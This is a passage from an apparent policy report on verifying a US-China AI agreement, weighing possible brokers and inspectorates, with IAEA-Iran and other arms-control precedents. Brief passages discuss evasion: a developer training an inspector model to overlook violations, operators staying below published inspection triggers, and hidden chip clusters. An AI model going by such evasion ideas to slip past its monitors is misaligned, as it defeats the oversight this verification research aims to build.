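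Attempts to restart inspections have since broken down several times. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on an arrangement to resume cooperation, but UN sanctions returned later that month and Iran said it would suspend the arrangement (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, according to the IAEA. The IAEA's board then passed another resolution, and Iran formally cancelled the arrangement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

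The second war stopped inspections again in February 2026. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the interim deal between Iran and the United States gave inspectors access, although Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans for this (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). The fighting resumed in July. In September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The move was largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

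Iran argues that it can't safely open plants to inspectors while other countries keep bombing them. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, cites two rules of treaty law that allow a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events have made it impossible to meet or radically changed it. Najafi adds that the IAEA stopped work first, that it has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of nuclear material, and that the United States sponsored the resolution after bombing the plants it wants inspected. Iran also accuses the IAEA of giving Israel a justification for the strikes, which began a day after the board's vote.

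The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, makes the Western case. It argues that Iran can't suspend its obligations by itself, and that the board's June 2025 finding concerned questions Iran had failed to answer for more than six years. The board had to report the finding to the Security Council, but put this off at five meetings to give Iran more time. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the same four governments said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites.

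The Western case is stronger on the law, since the board does not have to prove diversion before it reports a country. Najafi also says that Iran has not suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. The danger was real during the bombing and may return, but it doesn't explain why Iran has never let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The agency is increasingly worried about that plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

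Iran's case against the board's neutrality is stronger than its case against the inspectors'. One of the governments on the board that judged Iran had also attacked it, and an up-to-date list of where Iran keeps its uranium would help anyone planning another attack. Iran's president said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, which suggests that access has become a bargaining tool.

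The IAEA still exists, but it can do very little in Iran. Between its September and November reports, it inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. It has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it last estimated at about 440 kg, enriched to up to 60%. That would contain around 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

UNSCOM and the Korean commission each existed to check a single conflict, so they had little left to do once one side shut them out. The OPCW and the IAEA each have well over 150 members and work in many countries, and most members still wanted that work done. An inspectorate created by only the United States and China would be more like the Korean commission. Other members would give it a reason to continue after a quarrel, though they couldn't get inspectors back into a data centre that a government had closed to them.

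Losing access would also matter sooner for AI than for uranium. Using the earlier figures, 100,000 chips running at 40% of their top speed for a year and a half could do about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, enough for 19 training runs of 10^26 operations each. An agreement could respond by treating a refusal of access as a breach after a few days, and by requiring operators to keep sealed copies of their records abroad, which would at least preserve what inspectors could have learned before they lost access.

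### Working on a rival's machines

The Swiss and Swedish teams in Korea depended on their hosts for vehicles, support staff and communications equipment. The Polish and Czechoslovak teams brought their own radio trucks, interpreters and cooks. An AI inspectorate would find it harder to equip itself, because American and Chinese companies provide most of the advanced chips, cloud services and AI models it might use.

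A neutral body can become vulnerable to pressure from a state by depending on that state's companies. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. An inspectorate that rented its computing from an American cloud company could lose its ability to check anything within a day, and that computing would take much longer to replace than email.

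Buying the chips would be safer for the inspectorate than renting them, because an angry supplier could refuse to sell newer chips but could not switch off the old ones. These would become less useful as developers moved to different hardware, so the inspectorate would fall behind gradually instead of stopping at once. At roughly $30,000 each, the 1,000 chips needed to re-run 1% of a large training run would cost $30 million, and another 250 would cover five years of breakdowns if 5% failed every year.

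Even a chip that inspectors own may contain flaws hidden by its maker. Inspectors could run the same check on American and Chinese chips and compare the results, hoping that the two governments had not planted matching flaws. But they would have to tolerate the usual small differences between chips, where a cheat might be able to hide.

An AI model used as an inspector would raise similar problems. If the inspectorate used it through the developer's service, the developer could withdraw it, change it or see the inspectorate's questions. Holding a copy of the weights would prevent all three, but the developer might have trained the model to overlook certain violations, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect that by examining the weights.

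## Which states could broker between the United States and China?

Most of the countries that might broker an AI agreement between the United States and China rely on chips from one of the two, which weakens them as brokers, just as it weakens inspectorates. It is also unclear whether the United States and China want a broker, since they already talk directly.

### Talking without a go-between

The United States and China needed a go-between around 1970, when they had no diplomatic relations. President Nixon sent messages to Beijing through Pakistan, which was friendly with both. In July 1971 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing. The two governments then opened a direct channel in Paris and no longer needed Pakistan to carry messages.

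The United States and China have had plenty of direct contact in 2026. Trump and Xi have met three times, and officials on a new joint Board of Trade held their first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent proposed the AI incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the presidents agreed to it within the week.

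Relations between the United States and China could worsen quickly. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, but that assurance doesn't cover their successors. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think that new American chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain the relationship. If the talks broke down, both governments would want a broker they already knew, so there is a case for giving one a small job now.

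A broker could also help during the talks. Providing a venue is the easiest way to help, so it adds little. In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and changing hosts does not seem to have delayed them. A broker would help more by writing a single draft for both governments to adopt.

Unofficial talks let academics and former officials try out ideas that governments aren't ready to propose. They are useful, but they don't need a third country. Edelman, interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security.

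A broker could probably help most by bringing in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi can serve American or Chinese companies, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would give inspectors no right to enter them. A broker that the host countries trusted could negotiate access for both rivals.

### What Singapore has already drafted

Singapore is the most obvious candidate, because it needs both countries and works hard to stay on good terms with them. American warships use its naval base, and China is its largest trading partner. It hosted a meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015, and Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un in 2018, which cost it about S$16 million. In both cases it mainly provided the venue and security.

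On AI, Singapore has helped with the substance too. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts the open problems into three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that even competitors have reason to share, such as verification methods. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped convene the meeting, told *WIRED* that Singapore won't build the most powerful AI, so it has an interest in getting the countries that will build it to talk to each other.

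The Consensus does not bind any government. It resembles the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts on the nuclear test ban, but the Group had a mandate from governments and two decades to run trials.

Singapore's officials have also compared their own AI frameworks with those of the United States and China. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that a Singaporean regulator and a Chinese government research academy have finished mapping their AI governance frameworks against each other. Singapore had also mapped its testing framework, AI Verify, against the main American framework. Mapping identifies matching requirements, so that a company that has met one framework's requirement doesn't have to prove the same thing again for the other.

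Mapping could also help negotiators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Singapore's framework has 50 requirements, of which 40 have a Chinese counterpart and 40 an American one. Then at least 30 must have both, and those would make a good first draft of common terms.

Singapore made its most ambitious proposal in September 2026, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty would set out principles and create institutions for cooperation (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan suggested that a new body might do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. He also called for rigorous testing before release, but thought it was too late to ask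 for a halt.

The UN climate convention shows how slow this approach can be. Governments signed it in 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005, without the United States. AI developers would release many generations of models in 13 years. The United States is also unlikely to sign such an agreement on AI, given Trump's opposition to global AI rules.

In the week of Balakrishnan's speech, Singapore also joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. A broker can hold that view, but it would have to set it aside when drafting terms for a president who rejects it.

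### Praise from Washington, an invitation from Beijing

China has invited Singapore to join its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and in September Singapore was still considering it (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on export controls (The Business Times, *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation*, 2026). Two weeks earlier the United States had listed Singapore among the countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips reaching China, and had begun to require licences for advanced chips sent there (Garekar, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, 2026).

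Singapore's own actions are better evidence of where it stands than the invitation and the praise, which came from the rivals. It is investigating whether Megaspeed, a local cloud company, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. American agents and Singaporean officials checked the company in June 2025, according to The Business Times. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the government can help American officials check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. In December 2025 Singapore also signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supply chains for AI. It has not moved as fast on the Chinese invitation.

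On chips, at least, Singapore tilts towards Washington. Its help with export controls directly restricts Chinese companies, whereas its work with China on AI rules doesn't harm the United States. The most likely reason is that Singapore can't easily refuse the country that licenses its chips, though it may not care which rival gains. The day after the new licensing rule appeared, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was seeking "trusted access" to American technology for legitimate businesses, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

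Singapore's government explains its cooperation by saying that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). This principle should cover Chinese laws too. China restricts exports of rare earths, which the arms industry needs. If Beijing asked to check whether firms in Singapore were passing them on to American arms makers, Singapore's reply would show whether it treats China and the United States alike.

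A biased mediator can still be useful, so the bias would matter less in drafting an agreement than in judging compliance. The chip investigations are also useful practice for verification. Helberg pointed out that knowing where a chip is installed doesn't reveal who is using it "from the other side of the world", and an AI inspectorate would have the same problem.

### A villa in Geneva

In April 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* describes how the Swiss foreign ministry urged both governments to meet in Geneva. Switzerland's president went to Washington, and its foreign minister went to Beijing. When the delegations arrived in May, Swiss leaders met each one separately to settle the agenda and logistics, but they did not join the talks or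 draft any text. After two days the United States agreed to cut tariffs to 30% and China to 10%, for 90 days.

The article urges other countries to copy the Swiss, but it probably gives the Swiss too much credit. High tariffs were severely reducing trade, so both governments badly needed to talk, and they later continued the talks in other cities. The Swiss did help by sparing each side from having to ask for talks first.

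Hosting talks did not protect Switzerland from US tariffs. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and it did not agree to lower the rate to 15% until November. Switzerland's neutrality has also become easier to dispute. It adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia then refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Beijing could react similarly if Switzerland joined Western sanctions on China.

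Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that it should cost about six million francs and that sponsors are to have no influence. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will be responsible for achieving the summit's broad aims of using AI for innovation and social progress and developing it responsibly. The aims don't include an agreement between the United States and China, but if both countries attend, the summit would be a convenient place for their officials to meet quietly.

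Beijing might be less comfortable with Switzerland's politics. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking in Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, warned of arbitrary surveillance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland chairs the coalition of about 40 governments this year. China is not a member and could easily see the warning as aimed at it.

Swiss scientists could staff a testing centre, but equipping it would be harder. Switzerland's leading public supercomputer, Alps, uses more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and a testing centre would probably depend on American suppliers too.

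### Mediators with American chips

The Gulf states have more recent experience as mediators than the other candidates. Qatar helped secure the interim deal between the United States and Iran in June, though the deal soon collapsed. The United Arab Emirates has arranged exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine. Gulf governments are also rich enough to back an agreement with a large guarantee fund.

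The AI industries of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates depend heavily on American chip licences. G42, an Emirati company with a temporary exemption from licensing, sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Both countries joined Pax Silica in January 2026. They would struggle to convince Beijing that they could rule against the United States on any matter involving chips.

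A Gulf data centre might still be a good place to test joint inspection. Chinese and American inspectors could jointly carry out the chip counts and user checks already required at licensed sites, on machines that hold neither government's secrets. Washington would have to allow it, and inspectors would need an emergency plan, since Iran fired on Gulf states early in this year's war.

### Power from certificates

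*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of how countries positioned between the United States and China can gain influence. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, even with access to all its weights. Regulators therefore check how developers built and tested a model, much as drug regulators can approve a medicine without knowing exactly why it works. This gives power to whoever runs the audits and issues the certificates. The two countries can't credibly check each other, so a technically capable country with ties to both could check them instead.

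Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies. Singapore practises selective alignment, working with each power on particular tasks without joining either camp. South Korea delays and hedges, and India tries to change what the negotiations are about.

South Korea has good reasons to delay choosing between the United States and China. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, according to Tran. But it is also a US ally that hosts about 28,500 American troops. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.

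These gains did not last. In August 2025 the United States said it would withdraw the waivers, and it later replaced them with permission that must be renewed each year. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of a Biden-era rule on chip exports as a success, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025.

South Korea has been more a host than a mediator. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. A year earlier, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a blueprint for responsible use, but China did not. South Korea may be more useful as a source of evidence. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the special memory that advanced AI chips need, so their sales records could help inspectors estimate how many AI chips exist. The records would not cover chips that use Chinese memory.

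According to Tran, India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion. It hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, and the Swiss president has since called it a key partner for the Geneva summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). India's focus on development and inclusion can attract many developing countries, but it has had less success in bringing the United States and China together. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, China signed a statement on inclusive AI and the United States refused.

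India would also be hard for China to accept as a broker. A clash on their disputed border killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020, and India belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia that China regards as directed against it.

### Has anyone accepted a certificate?

If Tran is right, the United States or China should sometimes accept a swing state's word for something it can't check itself. In the chip trade, Washington has preferred its own checks. It put Singapore on its risk list despite years of cooperation, and Wong responded by offering to help with American checks. In Saudi Arabia, Washington relies on an American consultant. The South Korean waivers were a kind of American certificate, given to Korean companies' factories in China.

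This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the United States and China don't yet have an AI agreement for anyone to certify. Tran also makes modest claims, describing the paper as an initial exploration, not assuming that the three countries chose their strategies deliberately, and leaving out the Emirates. Singapore's mapping exercises fit the theory fairly well because they make the country an interpreter between two sets of rules, but they concern companies' paperwork, not secrets the governments keep from each other.

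The theory's main weakness is that it treats two obstacles as one. Nobody understands how a model works, and its developer won't show it to a rival. Singapore can't explain a model's inner workings any better than Washington can, so a certifier could help mainly with secrecy. It could do so only if both sides showed it what they hide from each other, or let it test their models without seeing them, as Google let Singapore's AI Safety Institute do in August. A similar test of a leading Chinese model would be better evidence of brokerage than another declaration.

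### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate's position in December 2026.

| Candidate | Ties to the United States | Ties to China | Technical capacity | Own stake | Record as mediator | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Close security partner, needs American chips | Largest trading partner | High, with its own AI testing institute | Data centres and open trade | Hosts summits, drafts common AI terms | High |
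| Switzerland | Relies on American chips, exposed to tariffs | Free trade agreement | Strong science, less experience of testing AI | Geneva's role as a diplomatic centre | Long, including the 2025 tariff truce | High for hosting |
| Gulf states | Military partners, chips under licence | Major oil customer | Large data centres, many foreign experts | Heavy investment in AI | The most active recently | High in general, untested on AI |
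| South Korea | Military ally | Major chip customer | Very high | Chip exports to both sides | Mostly as a host | Low, prefers not to choose |
| India | Growing technology partner | Disputed border | Many engineers, few advanced chips | Rivalry with China | Leads summits, has not mediated between these two | Moderate |

Singapore looks best placed to draft terms and bring in its neighbours. It will chair ASEAN, the association of South-east Asian states, in 2027, and according to Yew, Wong sees opportunities there to build bridges between the two powers. ASEAN has no common position on either China's AI organisation or Pax Silica, so Singapore could start by asking its neighbours to allow both rivals' inspectors into the same data centres. Switzerland would be a safer host for a formal signing, because China has less reason to associate it with American chip controls.

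All five candidates have closer ties to Washington than to Beijing on advanced chips, which makes it hard to find the pair of mediators that Kydd's model suggests, one friendly to each side. Pakistan might serve as the one friendly to Beijing. It buys most of its imported weapons from China, and this year its army chief had direct access to Trump. Beijing might believe a warning from Pakistan about what the Americans would refuse, though it could not believe the same warning from an American ally. Pakistan has little expertise in advanced AI, but it would not need much to carry that message, and Singapore could help with the drafting.

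## Which bodies could verify an AI agreement?

A broker can manage with good contacts and a few experts, but a verifier needs inspectors, money and a legal right to enter other countries' data centres. No body currently has all three for AI. The candidates are a new treaty agency, an office run jointly by the United States and China, existing international bodies, national AI institutes and private auditors.

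### A new inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that would deal with industry as the OPCW does and gather data as the CTBTO does. They describe three layers:

- A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud AI services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.
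- An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically.

The network would be weaker than the CTBTO's. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but electricity and cloud records are in the country that inspectors want to check, where the government could alter them. Chip exports are easier to check because the seller and the buyer both keep records, but those checks would miss chips that China makes for itself.

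The automatic trigger could use more than one warning sign. Suppose there are 1,000 compliant data centres, and that unusual power use and unusual traffic between chips each appear in a given month at 5% of compliant sites and 80% of cheating ones. If power use alone triggered inspections, inspectors would make 50 unnecessary visits a month and miss 20% of cheating sites. If they waited for both signs, they would make two or three unnecessary visits a month but miss 36% of cheating sites. The real number of unnecessary visits under the two-sign rule would be higher, because a busy compliant site would often show both signs. A sensible compromise would be to ask for records after one sign and send inspectors after two.

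If the agency published its trigger for a visit, operators would soon learn to stay just below it. The agency could instead change the rule every month, give both governments a sealed copy, and open it at the end of the month. Each government could then check that the agency had not invented a rule to justify a visit.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives more detail on how such an agency would make decisions. All members would meet in a conference, and a technical secretariat would carry out inspections. An executive council of 15 would sit between them, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection. No member would have a veto, so the council could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that government's objection.

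The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that the agency monitors. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to do 10^24 operations, so one small hidden group could not break the ban quickly. A hundred such groups working together could do it in about a week, which is presumably why the draft also forbids owners from networking them.

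The head of the secretariat could tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, and the council would then vote on whether to keep the change. This is a good way to deal with developers needing less compute every year, but it would also let one official halt a great power's training run overnight. The council could remove that official by a two-thirds vote, the same kind of vote that removed José Bustani from his job at the OPCW.

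Money would be less of a problem. Members would pay on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If either stopped paying, the agency would lose about a fifth of its income, as UNESCO did in 2011.

Protecting secrets would be the hardest part. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to give the agency all its training code, supervised access to its data and, on request, copies of the model. The agency would promise to share nothing unless it found a violation. Governments that shared MIRI's fears might accept this, but one that merely considered AI dangerous would probably not hand so much to an agency whose staff it did not control.

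A new agency would also take time to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it was signed, and the nuclear test ban treaty has still not done so after 30 years.

### An office for two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes a council that would start with only the United States and China and add other powerful states later. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. But a council of two can't outvote either member, so an inspection of a Chinese site would need China's vote. The design therefore supports each government's own efforts to find violations, including through its intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not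 yet exist.

A joint office with a smaller job would be much easier to set up. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would consult after an incident and review what had happened. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. That precedent is worrying because those talks were among the military channels Beijing closed in August 2022.

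The main advantage of a joint office is speed. American and Soviet inspectors started work less than seven months after their leaders signed the INF Treaty. An AI office could grow out of the existing dialogue, and its engineers could come from the governments and companies that know the most about the technology.

An office of this kind would fail most of the five tests of independence, since each government would control half the money and half the staff and could close the office by withdrawing. This would matter little for relaying messages or running a laboratory but a lot for inspections, because whatever the American staff saw in a Chinese data centre would presumably reach Washington. Joint inspection therefore doesn't ease the trade-off between transparency and security unless sealed equipment replaces most of the human inspection.

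The two sides could develop that equipment through a joint office. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by the risk that working together would advance dangerous capabilities or reveal secrets. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols are well suited to cooperation.

A team of American, Chinese and European researchers has begun to work out what verification might involve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum on 24 November, turns governments' goals into specific claims that someone could check. It discusses three complementary ways of checking, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the United States and China could do research and development on verification that both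 would trust.

A promise to test dangerous models before release is too vague to verify, but someone could check the claim that "the developer ran this test on this model before this date". An auditor could read the developer's records, a computer could check a cryptographic proof, or a device in the data centre could record what ran there. If engineers from both countries in an agreement tried all three methods on the same harmless model, they would learn which was easiest to fool.

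Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The twelve authors don't speak for their governments, but negotiators could still use a list of methods that came from both countries, as the test ban negotiators used the work of the Group of Scientific Experts.

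The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would give this kind of research an official sponsor. The institute was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

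### The IAEA and the UN panel

The IAEA already has inspectors, legal immunity for them and decades of practice, all of which a new agency would lack. But its statute covers atomic energy, and few of its staff know much about AI chips. An amendment to the statute takes effect only when two thirds of all members have accepted it, and one that members approved in 1999 to enlarge the board had still not taken effect 25 years later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the IAEA an extra AI duty, and they are probably right. The agency is also in a dispute with Iran, and a quarrel over American data centres could damage its nuclear work.

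The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses published research but has no power to inspect anything. Its 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They stay out of military matters and don't tell governments what to do. The General Assembly set the panel's terms in August 2025, together with those of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that first met in July 2026. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, while China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI.

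The panel's experts could still help a verifier by publishing a yearly estimate of how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, which negotiators could use to adjust a threshold. But the experts would need data from the leading companies to estimate this well, and most of those companies are American.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only new international body for AI that governments have created by treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, in the presence of the UN secretary-general, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)).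 Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by 6 November, when China's legislature ratified the agreement, making China the first to do so.

The United States, the EU's members, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore have not signed. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) suggests that the United States rejects AI regulation in general, that the EU has its own law and that India is wary of an organisation that Pakistan has joined.

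WAICO has no power to inspect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. It allows WAICO to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, support open-source software and work with the UN. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, so a government could put a training run out of its reach by calling the run military. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that WAICO should have authority to monitor compliance, but the signatories did not give it that authority.

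WAICO's finances and voting rules would not reassure Washington either. Magliveras notes that it can accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments if its council approves. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 will make a quorum, and as few as 18 could pass a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, when two members would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. The headquarters is in Shanghai, where China could shut out staff it disliked.

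These rules may not matter much in practice, because WAICO mainly exists to spread AI. Veronika Blablová, quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it mostly combines projects that China was already running with individual countries. She adds that it could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to trick into misbehaving than leading Western ones. Such testing would be useful, but the United States would have no reason to accept the results as proof of Chinese compliance.

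### Government testing institutes

National AI institutes already do some of a verifier's work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Singapore's institute ran the double-blind test of a Google model in August. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models. Access usually depends on the developer's consent, though the US government has introduced reviews of leading models before release. Blablová lists these reviews among the government's "confusing and rapidly changing policies".

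An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but not China. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, scholars at Tsinghua and two other research institutions started the China AI Development and Safety Research Network in February 2025. It is the nearest Chinese counterpart, but it brings together existing research institutions and seems to have no power to make companies submit their models. Foreign institutes could at least discuss methods with it. China Focus also reports that the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced models.

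Testing is also lopsided at present. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so the American institute can download and test them without permission. Chinese testers can't download the leading American models, and their developers don't sell to customers in China. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The findings may well be accurate, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a US government office would have published the opposite result.

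Although a national institute is not neutral, it could still help verify an agreement. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international body examines another state's activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as the other state's AI institute. The government doing the checking would usually prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the government being checked would prefer indirect verification because its own institute would keep its secrets.

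Indirect verification is common in other fields. In civil aviation, an international organisation checks that governments enforce the rules on their own airlines. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, send experts to assess each other's systems. The United States and China both belong to the task force, so the idea would not be new to either.

Verification by a national institute works well when the likely cheat is a company that its own government wants to catch, but badly when the cheat is the government itself. An American institute that found OpenAI exceeding a compute threshold would have good reason to act, but it might never have any record of a secret training run by the US military.

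### Auditors and cloud companies

Private auditors could start soonest because they need only a contract to get access, and they have some of the most skilled staff. METR has worked inside Anthropic, AVERI has tested a Google model, and Alvarez & Marsal checks how customers use a Saudi supercomputer. But all three are American, and each got its access from a company or government that could withdraw it.

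Chinese auditors could work alongside them, on the same terms as the two inspection companies suggested for chip shipments. The bigger limitation is that an auditor sees only what its client shows it, so it can check a declared data centre but cannot search for an undeclared one.

Cloud companies could act as a second kind of private verifier. *Verification of Frontier AI*, from the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the new panel, describes how this might work. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the cloud company would check that it had done so before renting it the computers. Governments already rely on banks to check customers' identities and on airlines to check passenger lists.

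The arrangement would produce two reports on each training run, one from the developer and one from the company that owns the chips, so both would have to lie for a false declaration to go unnoticed. It would be less useful where the developer owns the chips, as Google does when it trains models in its own data centres. Developers could also avoid it by renting computers in a country that had not joined the agreement.

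### Is an international agency necessary?

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues takes no position on whether governments need an international institution to verify AI agreements. They see the strongest case for one when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure, or when members want to pool resources. Two states could manage without one. An institution also has to be open enough for its members to trust it but discreet enough to handle their secrets, and these aims are in tension.

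An institution could run a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues argue that hosting one would give a country little power over the rivals, and suggest building several in different countries so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close its own. Over time, the United States and China could also move more of their ordinary computing to these centres in equal steps, so that each would lose chips if it left the agreement. Two governments could build one centre by themselves, but running several across different countries would require a permanent staff.

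Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The most advanced work may be secret, and AI products have huge numbers of users, serve both civilian and military purposes, spread fast and can be built into many other systems. Kozyulin says verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible for technical reasons.

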